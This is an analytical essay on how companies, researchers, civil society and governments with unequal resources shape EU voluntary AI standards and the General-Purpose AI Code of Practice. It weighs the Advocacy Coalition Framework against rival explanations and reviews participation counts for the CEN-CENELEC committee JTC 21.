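# Coalitions and Unequal Resources in the Drafting of Voluntary AI Standards and Codes

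## What voluntary AI standards and codes are, and who drafts them

Voluntary AI standards and codes of practice set out how organisations should build, test and manage artificial intelligence, but no law requires anyone to follow them. One might require a company to keep records of its risk assessments, while another might require it to let outsiders test a model before release. Each such requirement is a safety criterion, and its stringency is how much an organisation must do to meet it.

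Companies, safety researchers, civil society groups and governments all take part in the drafting, with different aims and unequal resources. A large developer can pay engineers and lawyers to attend for years, while a small charity may have one person who does this among other work. Because adoption is voluntary, the drafters need the consent of the companies whose conduct they hope to change. A company can decline to sign a code it dislikes, whereas it would have to obey a statute even if it had lobbied against it.

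### Four kinds of text

Formal standards come from recognised standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), or their European counterparts CEN and CENELEC. An example is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, on how an organisation should manage its AI work. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business federation, treats it as the cornerstone of the field in *AI governance and standards* (2025). According to the ICC, organisations that adopt the standard show that they can evaluate and reduce risks and document data properly, and independent auditors can check the result. Such standards are voluntary in the sense that no law requires companies to adopt them, but the ICC also urges governments to cite them in regulation and write them into procurement, which would leave suppliers who want those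 contracts little choice.

Other texts are codes of practice that a law provides for. The main one is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU code), which the European Union's AI Act of 2024 called for and which appeared in July 2025. It is for providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models (those that can perform a wide range of tasks) and place them on the market. The code is voluntary only in the sense that providers can choose how to show they have met the Act's duties. They have to meet those duties whether or not they sign.

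Pledges negotiated with governments have no statutory basis. In 2023 the G7 countries adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and companies may report how they follow it through a framework run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. Although it is called a code, the Hiroshima document belongs with the pledges because adhering and reporting are both optional, and a company that stays out risks mainly its reputation.

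Industry bodies also set standards by themselves. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a consortium of companies, maintains a specification for recording where an image or video came from. The industry standards authority now planned for AI would be a similar drafting body. Such bodies need no public mandate. Nobody has to use their standards, though a firm may find it awkward not to adopt them once its partners have.

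### Presumption of conformity

Among formal standards, harmonised standards carry the most legal weight. The European Commission requests them from the European standards bodies to support a particular EU law. Article 40 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires authorities to presume that a system which conforms to a harmonised standard also conforms to the matching legal requirements, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The Commission explains in its answers to common questions about AI standards that this "presumption of conformity" shifts the burden of proof to the authority, which has to show that the system breaks the law. A provider that didn't follow the standard would have to show that its system complies.

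*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, states that the presumption arises only after the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Publication by the standards body is not enough. Before publishing the reference, the Commission reviews the standard's substance, using an annex that maps each legal requirement to the clauses meant to satisfy it.

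Human oversight is one of the ten areas in which the Commission has requested standards for high-risk AI systems. The Act states the requirement in general terms, and the standard supplies the detail. If the drafters settle on a lenient test and the Commission accepts it, whoever passes the test is presumed to comply, and a regulator who thinks the law demands more has to prove it. The members of a technical committee therefore come close to deciding what the law requires in practice. If the standard leaves a requirement out altogether, the presumption does not cover it, and the legal duty remains without any detail on how to meet it.

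Harmonised standards also matter to some manufacturers because certain product laws let a maker that has applied them assess its own product, without an outside assessor. The amended AI Act extends that option to products containing high-risk AI only if the maker has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for such systems. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The legislators' reasons included the late arrival of standards and the late appointment of national authorities. Slow drafting of a voluntary text can thus delay a binding law. The regulation does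 not suggest that anyone stalled on purpose, but participants who would gain from delay have little reason to hurry.

### What signing the EU code does

The EU code is based on Article 56 of the Act, under which the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes. Article 53(4) lets providers of general-purpose models use such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the code as a placeholder because the duties took effect twelve months after the Act did, while standards would take three years or more.

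The European Union stated in the recitals to the 2026 amendment that codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", a benefit the Commission describes as unique to harmonised standards. Commentators have sometimes confused the two instruments. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, a legal commentary on the process, wrongly states that signatories gain a presumption of compliance with the Act. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a binding decision that would have given the code general validity across the Union. The Commission still assesses whether a code covers the relevant duties, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the Member States sit, and publishes its finding. It has found the EU code adequate.

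Signing the code brings modest benefits, though it does not shift the burden of proof. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code, enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they follow it, which should make supervision more predictable and reduce paperwork. The AI Office also undertook, for the first year from August 2025, to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A provider that refuses to sign does not get these benefits but still has all the same duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce with fines since 2 August 2026.

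### How a text is made

The route from mandate to use differs between the two European instruments, most of all in who holds the pen.

| Step | Harmonised standard for the AI Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The Commission's request names the legal requirements to cover | Article 56 names the duties to cover; the AI Office opens the process |
| Choice of chairs | The standards bodies' joint AI committee, JTC 21, works under its own officers | The AI Office selects independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs |
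| First draft | Experts who join through their national standards bodies | The chairs and vice-chairs |
| Comments | Committee and working-group discussion, with Commission officials as observers | Working-group meetings and written comments, plus separate workshops for providers |
| Final wording | Consensus | Decision by the chairs |
| Adoption | Publication, Commission review, reference in the Official Journal | Assessment by the Commission and the AI Board |
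| Use | A provider applies the standard; there is nothing to sign | A provider signs |

The mandate limits which criteria the code can include, such as a criterion that outsiders test a model before release. Article 56 calls for measures to assess and manage systemic risks (roughly, large-scale risks from the most capable models) in proportion to their severity and probability, and outside testing fits that description. But the Commission insists that the code cannot add to the Act's obligations. An opponent can therefore argue that the criterion exceeds the mandate, and if the argument succeeds, the criterion is dropped without any debate on whether outside testing makes models safer.

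The choice of chairs matters most when the chairs also write the text. Thirteen experts led the drafting of the EU code, and MediaLaws objects that the members of the four working groups, about 300 in each, had no part in the writing. Whoever writes the first version also sets the default, so critics of outside testing have to argue for removing it if it is included, and supporters have to find the time and allies to add it if it isn't.

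A criterion is most likely to change gradually during comment rounds. Objectors seldom need to have it removed, because weakening it is often enough. In a requirement for outside testing, for example, "must" can become "should", a separate team within the company can replace the outside testers, or the requirement can be limited to models above some threshold. The heading stays in place after any of these changes, so a reader who only checks whether the final text mentions outside testing would miss that the requirement had been weakened. Commenters can also add to the text at this stage by supplying wording that the drafters can use.

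Access to the comment rounds was unequal. MediaLaws lists the channels open to working-group members: online polls during meetings, speaking slots for ten preselected people per meeting, a form for questions and a questionnaire. Written comments were due within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an official page from the drafting period. It says providers also had workshops with the chairs because they were the code's main addressees. The Act gives some basis for this distinction, since Article 56 provides for the AI Office to invite providers "to participate" in drawing up a code, whereas civil society, academia and other stakeholders "may support the process". But the article also requires the AI Office and the Board to aim for codes that take due account of everyone's interests, including those of affected persons. MediaLaws concludes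 that the workshops favoured the most powerful participants. The complaint about unequal access is well founded, but the list of meetings cannot show whether the extra access changed the code's wording.

Standards bodies decide by consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest on a point of substance. Unanimity is not required. The procedure is slow, but the ICC defends the slowness as necessary for quality and public trust. A company that keeps objecting to the outside-testing criterion may get the wording softened simply because the others want to finish. A rights group can also hold out, if it can afford to keep participating. No participant could block the EU code in this way. Its chairs weighed the comments and decided, so participants had to persuade them, though the chairs still had to consider who would sign.

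At adoption, the Commission can withhold a reference to a standard or find a code inadequate. If it finds a code inadequate, Article 56 allows it to impose its own common rules. That possibility gives reluctant companies a reason to help finish a code they can accept. After adoption, a criterion can still fail if too few organizations use it. The text can also change, since the AI Office is to review the EU code at least every two years.

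### The four groups

Companies mostly want a single set of international rules, flexible enough to fit different products. The ICC asks that regional standards be identical to ISO and IEC standards wherever possible, so that firms do not have to comply twice. But the European Commission requested a new standard instead of using ISO/IEC 42001, because it judged that the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The ICC also considers it a problem that some participants use standards projects to advance public policy aims, though many civil society groups take part for that purpose.

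Companies' interests differ, however. The ICC concedes that smaller firms are often not involved in standards development or even aware of it, and a start-up may be unable to meet a requirement that a large developer can meet by hiring another compliance team. Firms that build products on other companies' models want more documentation than those companies may want to give. Publishers and other rightsholders, many of them also companies, took part in drafting the EU code to protect their work from unlicensed use in training.

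Safety researchers work in universities, institutes and testing organisations, and some work at AI companies. They generally want risk assessment before release, outside evaluation, incident reports, and wording precise enough for someone to check compliance. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) raise the common worry that the discretion left to providers, together with industry's part in standard-setting, could weaken the constraints on AI systems that act with little supervision. They make a legal argument about what may happen and do not measure whether it has. Two of the three work at The Future Society, a non-profit, so the categories of researcher and civil society overlap.

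Researchers disagree more deeply about which harms should take priority. Some focus on catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted weapons or systems that escape human control, and others focus on the errors and biases of systems already in use.

Civil society is divided in the same way. Rights groups, consumer organisations and trade unions press for protection against discrimination and surveillance and for a say for the people affected, while other groups worry about catastrophe. The two sides can both support outside testing and still fight over what the testers should look for, since time and pages are limited. Both are also short of staff. MediaLaws argues that the EU code's tight schedule suited large organisations and disadvantaged people who could not spend whole working days reading drafts, among them disabled people and single mothers.

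Governments want a text that arrives on time and that officials can enforce, and they want their own industries to prosper under it. These aims can conflict, as the 2026 amendment shows. Its stated aim was to reduce the burden of compliance without lowering the level of protection. The Commission and the Member States may disagree about where that balance lies, and public bodies from outside the EU, which observed the drafting of the code, have their own approaches to regulation. Unlike the other groups, governments have legal authority. The Commission describes its part in the EU code as facilitation, but it opened the process, picked the chairs and judged the result, so it could have influenced the text without drafting any of it.

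## The Advocacy Coalition Framework and its rivals as explanations

The Advocacy Coalition Framework (ACF) is a theory of how public policy changes when groups with opposed beliefs compete over it for years. The American political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published it in 1988 to explain "wicked" problems, in which people want different things, dispute the technical facts and act at several levels of government. AI standards fit that description, although the theory grew out of American energy and environmental policy. Sabatier and Weible (2007) restated the theory in *Theories of the Policy Process* and counted at least 54 new case studies since the late 1990s, on subjects including nuclear power, sport and domestic violence.

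If the ACF is right, the text a drafting group produces depends on what its members believe about AI policy as well as what they can spend. Simpler theories leave out beliefs and may explain just as much.

### Subsystems, coalitions and beliefs

Sabatier and Weible argue that modern policymaking is so complicated that people who want influence have to specialise. They do so within a policy subsystem, which consists of everyone who regularly tries to influence policy on one subject in one territory, including researchers and journalists as well as legislators, officials and interest groups. Sabatier and Weible advise looking for a subsystem's boundary in the institutions that structure how these people interact. American car pollution counted as a subsystem separate from air pollution in general because it had its own title in the Clean Air Act, agency offices and researchers.

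By that rule, a committee drafting an AI standard is one venue within a larger subsystem, such as EU policy on AI. Its members also meet in Parliament, at the Commission and in the press. A group that loses an argument in the committee can continue it in those other venues, so anyone who studied only the committee might wrongly conclude that the group had been defeated.

People within the subsystem look for allies who share their beliefs about the field, and those who also coordinate form an advocacy coalition. A subsystem usually has two to five coalitions. Coordination can be as loose as watching what an ally does and responding with something that complements it. A consumer group and a university laboratory would be coordinating if they read each other's comments on a draft and took care not to contradict them. Officials can belong to coalitions too.

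The beliefs come at three levels:

- Deep core beliefs are general values that apply to every field, such as how much to trust governments or markets, and people mostly acquire them in childhood.
- Policy core beliefs apply those values to one whole field. They cover whose welfare counts, how serious the problems are, what causes them and what part experts and the public should play.
- Secondary beliefs concern details, such as the rules of one programme or the causes of a problem in one place.

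Secondary beliefs change most easily because a narrow question takes less evidence to settle and fewer people have to agree. Around Lake Tahoe, on the California-Nevada border, developers and conservationists disagreed about whether to build at all. Sabatier and Weible suggest that the two sides might still agree to restrict building on steep slopes where erosion was severe.

Policy core beliefs resist change because people filter new information through what they already think. People also feel losses more keenly than gains, so they remember their defeats better than their victories. Together, these tendencies produce the "devil shift", in which people see opponents as less trustworthy, more malicious and more powerful than they probably are. A charity may see a company's request for a narrower definition as an attempt to gut the text, while the company's engineer sees it as a correction.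 Each side then has a reason to stay close to its allies and avoid the people it needs to bargain with.

### Resources and paths to change

Sabatier and Weible list six coalition resources: legal authority, public opinion, information, supporters who can be mobilised, money and skilful leadership. They treat legal authority as especially important because a dominant coalition has more members in official positions than its rivals. In the drafting of the EU code, a coalition that shared the chairs' beliefs had an advantage that its rivals could not easily match by submitting more comments. Money is useful mainly because it buys the other resources, for instance by paying for research. Coalitions without much money often rely on supporters, but demonstrations are of limited use to someone who has only days to rewrite a clause.

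Although these resources are easy to name, Sabatier and Weible admit that researchers have struggled to quantify them, and even more to add different kinds together. As a result, nobody can simply calculate which coalition ought to win.

Policy can change in four ways. The first is learning from experience and new information, which may take ten years or more and mostly affects secondary beliefs. The second is a shock from outside the subsystem, such as a recession or a change of government, which can move money, attention and authority from one coalition to another. The third is a shock from inside the subsystem, such as an oil spill that discredits the policies of those who oversee the oil industry. The fourth is a negotiated agreement between coalitions that have been fighting for years.

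For AI, an inside shock might be a serious accident involving a model that had passed its developer's own tests. The accident would cast doubt on the belief that developers can judge their own models, whereas a recession would change the coalitions' circumstances without showing that either coalition was wrong.

None of the paths guarantees change. Heinmiller compares two attempts to reform Canadian cannabis law in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, a set of conference abstracts from the International Public Policy Association. Decriminalisation failed between 2002 and 2006 and legalisation succeeded in 2018, although the conditions that the ACF treats as necessary were present both times. Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues write in *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change* that most research on the subject has described single cases that confirm one or more of the paths. Such research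 can't show how often a shock or a negotiation fails to produce change.

### When rival coalitions reach agreement

Negotiated agreement is the path that matters most to drafting groups, which exist to get rivals to accept a common text. Sabatier and Weible worked out nine conditions for it by combining the ACF with research on mediation. Koebele (2016) connects the ACF to the wider study of collaborative governance, in which public bodies and interest groups make decisions together. AI drafting groups meet the nine conditions unevenly.

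The basic condition is a "hurting stalemate", in which every side finds the present situation unacceptable. A side content with the status quo has no reason to give anything up. A provider that faces no testing requirement loses little if talks on a voluntary pledge collapse. The EU code put providers under more pressure, because the Commission could impose its own rules if the code failed. With harmonised standards, providers may even have a reason to delay agreement, since late standards were among the reasons for postponing the duties on high-risk systems.

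Agreement is also more likely when the parties have few other ways to pursue their aims, or only unattractive ones. Of the conditions for agreement, this is probably the one AI drafting groups meet least. A dissatisfied company can lobby legislators, promote a rival standard or decline to sign, and a dissatisfied charity can turn to the press or to members of parliament. Declining to sign the EU code was a weaker alternative, because the AI Act's duties applied anyway.

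Several conditions concern the design of the process:

- All the important groups should take part, including the difficult ones.
- A respected neutral should lead.
- Decisions should need consensus, because anyone left dissatisfied may wreck the agreement later.
- Members of different coalitions should fund the process.
- The same people should keep attending for a year or so at least, through half a dozen meetings or more, and report back regularly to those they represent.

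European standards committees have the consensus rule and more than enough time, but groups that cannot pay for that time drop out. The EU code had formally broad participation and independent chairs, took about ten months, and gave no group a veto. Neither process seems to have had balanced funding in Sabatier and Weible's sense. The Commission organised the code, and people who work on standards largely depend on their employers to cover their time.

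The last two conditions are trust and a dispute that is largely about facts. Sabatier and Weible think that purely moral disputes are not ready for negotiation, since neither side is likely to change the other's view. Whether outside testers find dangerous faults that a company's own staff miss is partly a factual question, and experiments could help answer it. How much risk a company may impose on the public is more of a moral question. Trust takes time to build, and the same people have to keep taking part, which is difficult for a small charity.

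These conditions give fair reason to expect rival coalitions in AI drafting groups to agree on details, but much less reason to expect them to agree on who should control a model's release.

### A worked example: testing by outsiders before release

Suppose a draft code requires providers to let independent testers examine a powerful model before release. The table describes two opposed coalitions in idealised form. It does not report survey answers, and few real organisations would hold every belief in a column.

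| Level of belief | Precaution coalition | Flexibility coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Deep core | Public authorities should protect people from powerful companies, even at some cost to growth. | Markets and professional judgement correct most mistakes, and governments should step in only where someone can show harm. |
| Policy core | A developer has a conflict of interest when it judges its own model, and the possible harms are grave enough to justify a check before release. | Developers understand their models best and must remain responsible for releasing them. Premature rules are a serious danger in themselves. |
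| Secondary | Testers need several weeks, deep access to the model and freedom to publish. The rule should cover many models. | A short examination under a confidentiality agreement is enough. The rule should cover only the most capable models. |

Companies need not all be in the right-hand column. A firm that builds products on other companies' models might welcome an independent check on those models. Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, also found groups with shared beliefs in the EU's 2020 AI consultation that cut across industry, civil society and public bodies.

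The third of the ACF's original hypotheses is that a coalition gives up secondary beliefs before it admits weaknesses in its policy core. Applied to this table, the hypothesis implies that both sides will bargain over the number of weeks, the capability threshold, the form of the report and the degree of confidentiality. The precaution coalition should give way on most of these before it accepts that a company's own staff can stand in for outsiders. The flexibility coalition should accept more testing and more paperwork about it before it lets an outsider block a release. The two sides should therefore fight hardest over the definition of "independent" and over what the text says about a model that fails.

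The prediction follows from the hypothesis only if negotiators concede points in roughly the order in which they would change their minds about them. The hypothesis is about what people come to believe, but a drafting group settles what they will accept, and a company can sign a clause it still thinks is foolish. The assumption is plausible, but Sabatier and Weible do not show it.

Small concessions can also add up. If the threshold rises until no existing model reaches it, no existing model has to be tested, even though the precaution coalition has kept its principle. The level of a belief indicates how hard people will defend it, but it is a poor guide to how much a change in the text matters in practice.

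Whether outside testing belongs at the secondary level is also debatable. Its place as one requirement in one code suggests that it does, but Sabatier and Weible assign some policy preferences to the policy core because they span the whole field, matter greatly to everyone and have divided people for some time. If outside testing has become that kind of issue, the coalitions will fight over whether the code includes it and hardly discuss the number of weeks. An analyst has to assign the level before reading the final text, because assigning it afterwards could make the theory fit any outcome.

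The precaution coalition is divided between people who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about present harms. This is a disagreement about policy core beliefs because it concerns the seriousness of problems. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues that the two communities can still support the same concrete measures without settling their differences over values, an arrangement known as an incompletely theorised agreement. It cites the regulation of military AI, where people from both communities have worked together for years. Similarly, in the California marine conservation disputes that Weible and Sabatier studied, commercial and recreational fishers both opposed protected areas but disagreed about what was causing the problem, and they coordinated partly in separate groups. The precaution coalition is likely to follow the same pattern, with members jointly demanding outside testers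 while disagreeing over what the testers should look for.

Evidence about testing could still affect the outcome even if neither side changed its mind. A later ACF hypothesis is that technical information can change policy in the short run by altering the views of policy brokers, the people who mediate between coalitions. The chairs of the EU code had a similar role, but they also had the power to decide.

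### Three rival explanations

Another possible explanation is business power, meaning that large companies get the text they want because they have more money and expertise than anyone else. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to American regulators, reviews earlier research on "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by supplying large amounts of technically complex information. Some of those researchers draw on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels to argue that AI firms pursue similar strategies, including controlling data and computing power and funding academic research.

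On this account, the requirement for outside testing will weaken wherever it most burdens the largest developers, such as by delaying a release or requiring access to an unreleased model. This holds whether the other side sees the point as a principle or a detail. The ACF also counts money and information as resources, so finding that rich organisations do well would not refute it. The business-power explanation is better than the ACF only if beliefs explain nothing more once resources are taken into account. Lake cites some evidence against that from Tallberg and colleagues, who found that shared beliefs mattered to influence on EU policy and that differences in resources alone did not explain it.

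*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, argues that small groups with much at stake organise more easily than large groups in which each member has little at stake. People benefit from a safer model whether or not they campaigned for it, so they are tempted to leave the work to others. A handful of developers bear the costs of outside testing, so each has good reason to send someone to every meeting. The benefit, a somewhat lower risk of harm, is spread over millions of people.

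Wealth and concentrated interest usually go together, but not always. Firms that sell testing services are small beside the large developers, yet a testing requirement could decide whether they have a business. Under the collective-action explanation, these firms should be active and fairly effective supporters of the requirement, whereas under the business-power explanation, the developers should outspend them. The collective-action explanation also implies that publishers with copyrights to protect should do better than rights groups that speak for the public at large, even if their budgets are alike.

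Sabatier and Weible offer three reasons why coalitions can overcome this problem. Shared beliefs and trust make cooperation easier, the devil shift makes people exaggerate the danger of losing, and loose coordination takes little effort. They conceded in 2007 that no empirical study had yet investigated these reasons. An IPPA abstract by Bonifant Cisneros suggests a more material solution. She traced cooperation among 32 people involved in Mexican obesity policy between 2012 and 2020, and found that dependence on others' resources did more to make cooperation possible than shared policy core beliefs did. An international donor's money helped health groups find common ground and settle on a sugar tax as their first campaign.

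**Institutional filtering.** Lake proposes that the legal form of a text largely determines which claims enter it. A consultation invites claims of every kind, but officials who draft law can use only those they can turn into obligations precise enough to administer and enforce. Who proposed a claim should therefore matter less than whether it works as a rule. A drafter can do little with "AI should serve human dignity" but could use "the provider shall give an independent tester access for four weeks" as written.

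Lake derives three predictions from this. First, conflict should depend more on how participants define the problem than on what type of organisation they belong to. Second, groupings that stress oversight and enforceable duties should resemble the final law more closely than those that stress broad values or industrial strategy. Third, official texts should put more emphasis on governance as they get closer to becoming binding. His results broadly agree with these predictions, though he measured the similarity of themes and did not claim to show influence.

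His argument concerns binding law, and general principles might be easier to include in a voluntary code. Still, a company has to know what it is promising when it signs, and somebody has to be able to check that it keeps the promise. A legal mandate like that of the EU code also excludes some proposals. The filter therefore probably applies to voluntary texts too, though perhaps less strictly to pledges than to standards.

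Filtering is hard to separate from business power because precise, workable wording takes lawyers and engineers, and organisations that can pay for them will pass the filter more often. A higher survival rate for company proposals would therefore fit either explanation. Researchers can better distinguish the two by looking at cases where a poor organisation submits a well-drafted clause or a rich one submits a vague appeal to competitiveness.

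### Where the ACF is weak

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith designed the framework to explain policy change over a decade or more, during which people's core beliefs barely change. A code drafted in ten months leaves no time for the slow learning they describe. Lake concluded that the ACF is a poor causal theory for a compressed process and used it only to classify beliefs. The ACF may still be useful for studying a short drafting round if the participants' coalitions have existed for years, but it has less to offer if they first met at the opening session.

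AI policy may be too young for settled coalitions. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, give three signs of a new subsystem: the issue has only recently reached the political agenda, little or no policy on it exists, and it is unclear which level of government should deal with it. In such fields they expect beliefs to be fluid and often inconsistent. People's policy core beliefs may not predict which measures they support, and people may cooperate as much with those who disagree with them as with those who agree. Trust, common opponents and the need for a partner's resources may explain alliances better than shared beliefs do. They set out to test these expectations on Swiss policy about fracking, food waste and antimicrobial resistance, with surveys of 22, 47 and 37 organisations.

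By 2026 the EU had a law on AI, a code and an office to supervise them, so the field there no longer clearly shows the second and third signs. Ingold and colleagues treat maturity as a matter of degree. They also note that when an established subsystem absorbs a new issue, its old coalitions carry over. People who had argued for years about data protection, copyright or product safety could have carried their alliances into AI drafting largely intact. How much of the ACF applies depends on whether they did.

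A harder problem is telling shared beliefs from shared interests. A developer that opposes outside testing may sincerely think that outsiders would do it badly, but it would also save money without them. Its comments on a draft will express the belief whether the real motive is belief or money. Research in other fields has had mixed results. A study of offshore oil leasing that Sabatier and Weible cite found that self-interest mattered more for economic groups than for groups with a cause. In Sweden's debate on nuclear power, politicians traded away some core beliefs for party unity and votes. But in the Californian marine disputes, beliefs predicted who worked with whom better than perceptions of power did.

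Both motives can operate within one coalition. Pechmann, in another of the IPPA abstracts, describes a coalition of researchers, officials and environmental groups that wanted to clear dumped munitions from German seas. Maritime companies quickly joined once they saw how much money the work would bring. Wesche and colleagues (2025) reviewed ACF research for what it says about environmental transitions and concluded that beliefs, access to resources and trust all help coalitions to coordinate. *Emotion and the Advocacy Coalition Framework* (2026) adds emotions, which can draw people into a coalition before their beliefs align, or even if they never do. Adding these factors makes the framework more realistic but also harder to refute.

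Some scholars doubt that the Advocacy Coalition Framework explains much. Dowding, in *The advocacy coalition framework*, calls it largely descriptive and argues that most of its hypotheses are relatively trivial, yet still have little empirical confirmation. Sabatier and Weible had already answered the complaint that any experienced practitioner can name the sides in a dispute. They replied that the framework aims to explain change over time, and that they state its hypotheses clearly enough for others to prove them wrong. Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025), in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, present the repeated revisions since the 1980s as part of the framework's development. Dowding's criticism has some force for drafting groups. The hypothesis that people give up details before principles sounds like common sense, and it is informative only where a rival theory predicts something else.

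### Predictions that evidence can test

The four explanations agree about many cases. For example, all four predict that a precise request from a rich company with a lot at stake will succeed if the drafters share the company's beliefs, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right. The table lists situations in which their predictions differ.

| Situation | ACF | Business power | Collective action | Institutional filtering |
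|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many organisations, rich and poor, submit equally precise wording | Success follows agreement with the core beliefs of those who decide | Rich organisations succeed more often | Organisations with concentrated stakes succeed more often | Rich and poor succeed at similar rates |
| A criterion changes between drafts | Details give way before principles | Whatever costs the largest firms most gives way | Duties that burden a few firms for a diffuse benefit give way | Vague passages become precise or disappear |
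| An organisation's beliefs and interests conflict | It sides with those who share its beliefs | No clear prediction | It sides with those who share its stakes | No clear prediction |
| A powerful company makes a vague request | It may survive if the deciders share the belief behind it | Drafters find words for it | It survives if few firms share the stake and all press for it | It drops out |

Comment records and successive drafts can provide evidence on the first, second and fourth situations if researchers judge the precision of each request without knowing who sent it. The third also requires interviews or membership records. For the second, researchers must also decide what counts as a principle before they look at the changes. In the IPPA abstracts, Fullerton and colleagues describe a method researchers could use. They coded 77 policy changes in Colorado's oil and gas regulation from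 2007 to 2017 by the level of belief each provision expressed, and compared each change with what came before it.

The ACF also predicts that, over a longer period, the core of a policy will stay the same while the coalition that established it remains in power, unless a higher authority imposes a change. A shock can make revision possible but does not guarantee it. For the EU code, this means that periodic reviews will adjust thresholds, deadlines and reporting forms but not who judges whether a model is safe enough to release. The ACF would have failed a fair test if a review changed who makes that judgment without a shock, a change in the people in charge, a new instruction from the legislature or a negotiated settlement between the coalitions.

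## Who takes part: counts of participants and interviews about barriers

Testing whether money or belief shapes a standard requires knowing who helped write it. Outsiders can't simply look this up for the AI Act's harmonised standards, because CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the experts in JTC 21, their joint committee on AI. Under their code of conduct, participants must not reveal each other's identity or employer without consent. The main public count is *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025 by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

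### Seats and votes in JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. Experts draft the standards in five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. The committee above the working groups makes strategic decisions and votes on drafts. Only the delegations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, can vote in that committee. Each national body settles its position beforehand in a "mirror committee" of its own members. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and then to a formal vote.

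Under Annex III of the EU's regulation on standardisation, four organisations have a right to take part but not to vote: the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), ANEC for consumers, ECOS for environmental groups and Small Business Standards (SBS).

A large company can influence the vote through several countries. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. This did not give Microsoft three votes, because a head of delegation must present the position agreed by the national "mirror" committee. But the company can argue for the same position in each mirror committee before the delegations meet. A trade union can also join a mirror committee if it has someone available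 to attend.

### What the count found

Corporate Europe Observatory compiled a list of 143 people, mostly by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It included people who claimed to belong to the committee or whom others clearly described as members, and added a few from other online sources such as speaker profiles. Of the 143, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the sample, while most European companies had one.

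The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete, and the Commission told it that the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 members, including everyone in the sample, then 57 were missing from the list. The business share would be 39 per cent if none of those 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and 68 per cent if all of them did. Civil society's share could be anywhere between 6.5 and 35 per cent. These extremes are unlikely, but the sample alone isn't enough to establish that business had a majority.

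Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online, but that seems too confident. A consultant who sells advice on AI standards has a commercial reason to advertise the work, while a public official may have none. Nobody knows in which direction such differences would bias the result.

How consultants are counted matters even more, because corporations alone supplied 38 per cent of the sample and reach a majority only if consultancies are counted with them. Insiders suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office, which is some reason to group the two. But consultants do not have to disclose their clients, and some may have worked for a public body or for no particular client.

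### The official replies

The committee's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a list of participants, but the European Commission did reply to the group's questions. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission conceded that industry still supplied most participants, but called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. It had no official breakdown. It also said that civil society experts were clearly more numerous than in work on other product safety laws. That may be true, but they could still be a small minority.

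Thirteen months later the European Commission gave a different account, citing a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts.

These statements may conflict less than they seem to. A self-employed consultant could have answered the questionnaire as an independent, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory would have counted the same person as business. If all 24 consultants in the group's sample are counted as independents instead, 62 per cent of the sample is from outside corporations. The membership may also have changed between the two counts. The Commission did not give a response rate, define "independent" or report a separate figure for civil society, and the results are on a platform that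 requires a login. Until someone publishes them, the questionnaire is weak evidence that the balance has shifted.

The evidence from national committees is firmer because some national bodies publish their members' names. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the members of three of these bodies. Its figures appear below, with an older study of ISO that it cites.

| Committee | Basis of the count | Business | Academia | Civil society |
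|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | 143 people found online | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France (AFNOR) | Published information | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom (BSI) | 89 listed members | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands | 52 listed members | 58% | Not given | Not given |
| ISO as a whole, 2004 | Earlier academic study | About half, including consultants | Under 10% | 3% |

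Findings from three countries cannot be generalized to all the members of CEN and CENELEC. But mirror committees decide how delegations vote, so an industry majority on a mirror committee matters more than one in a drafting group. The British committee had just two members from civil society.

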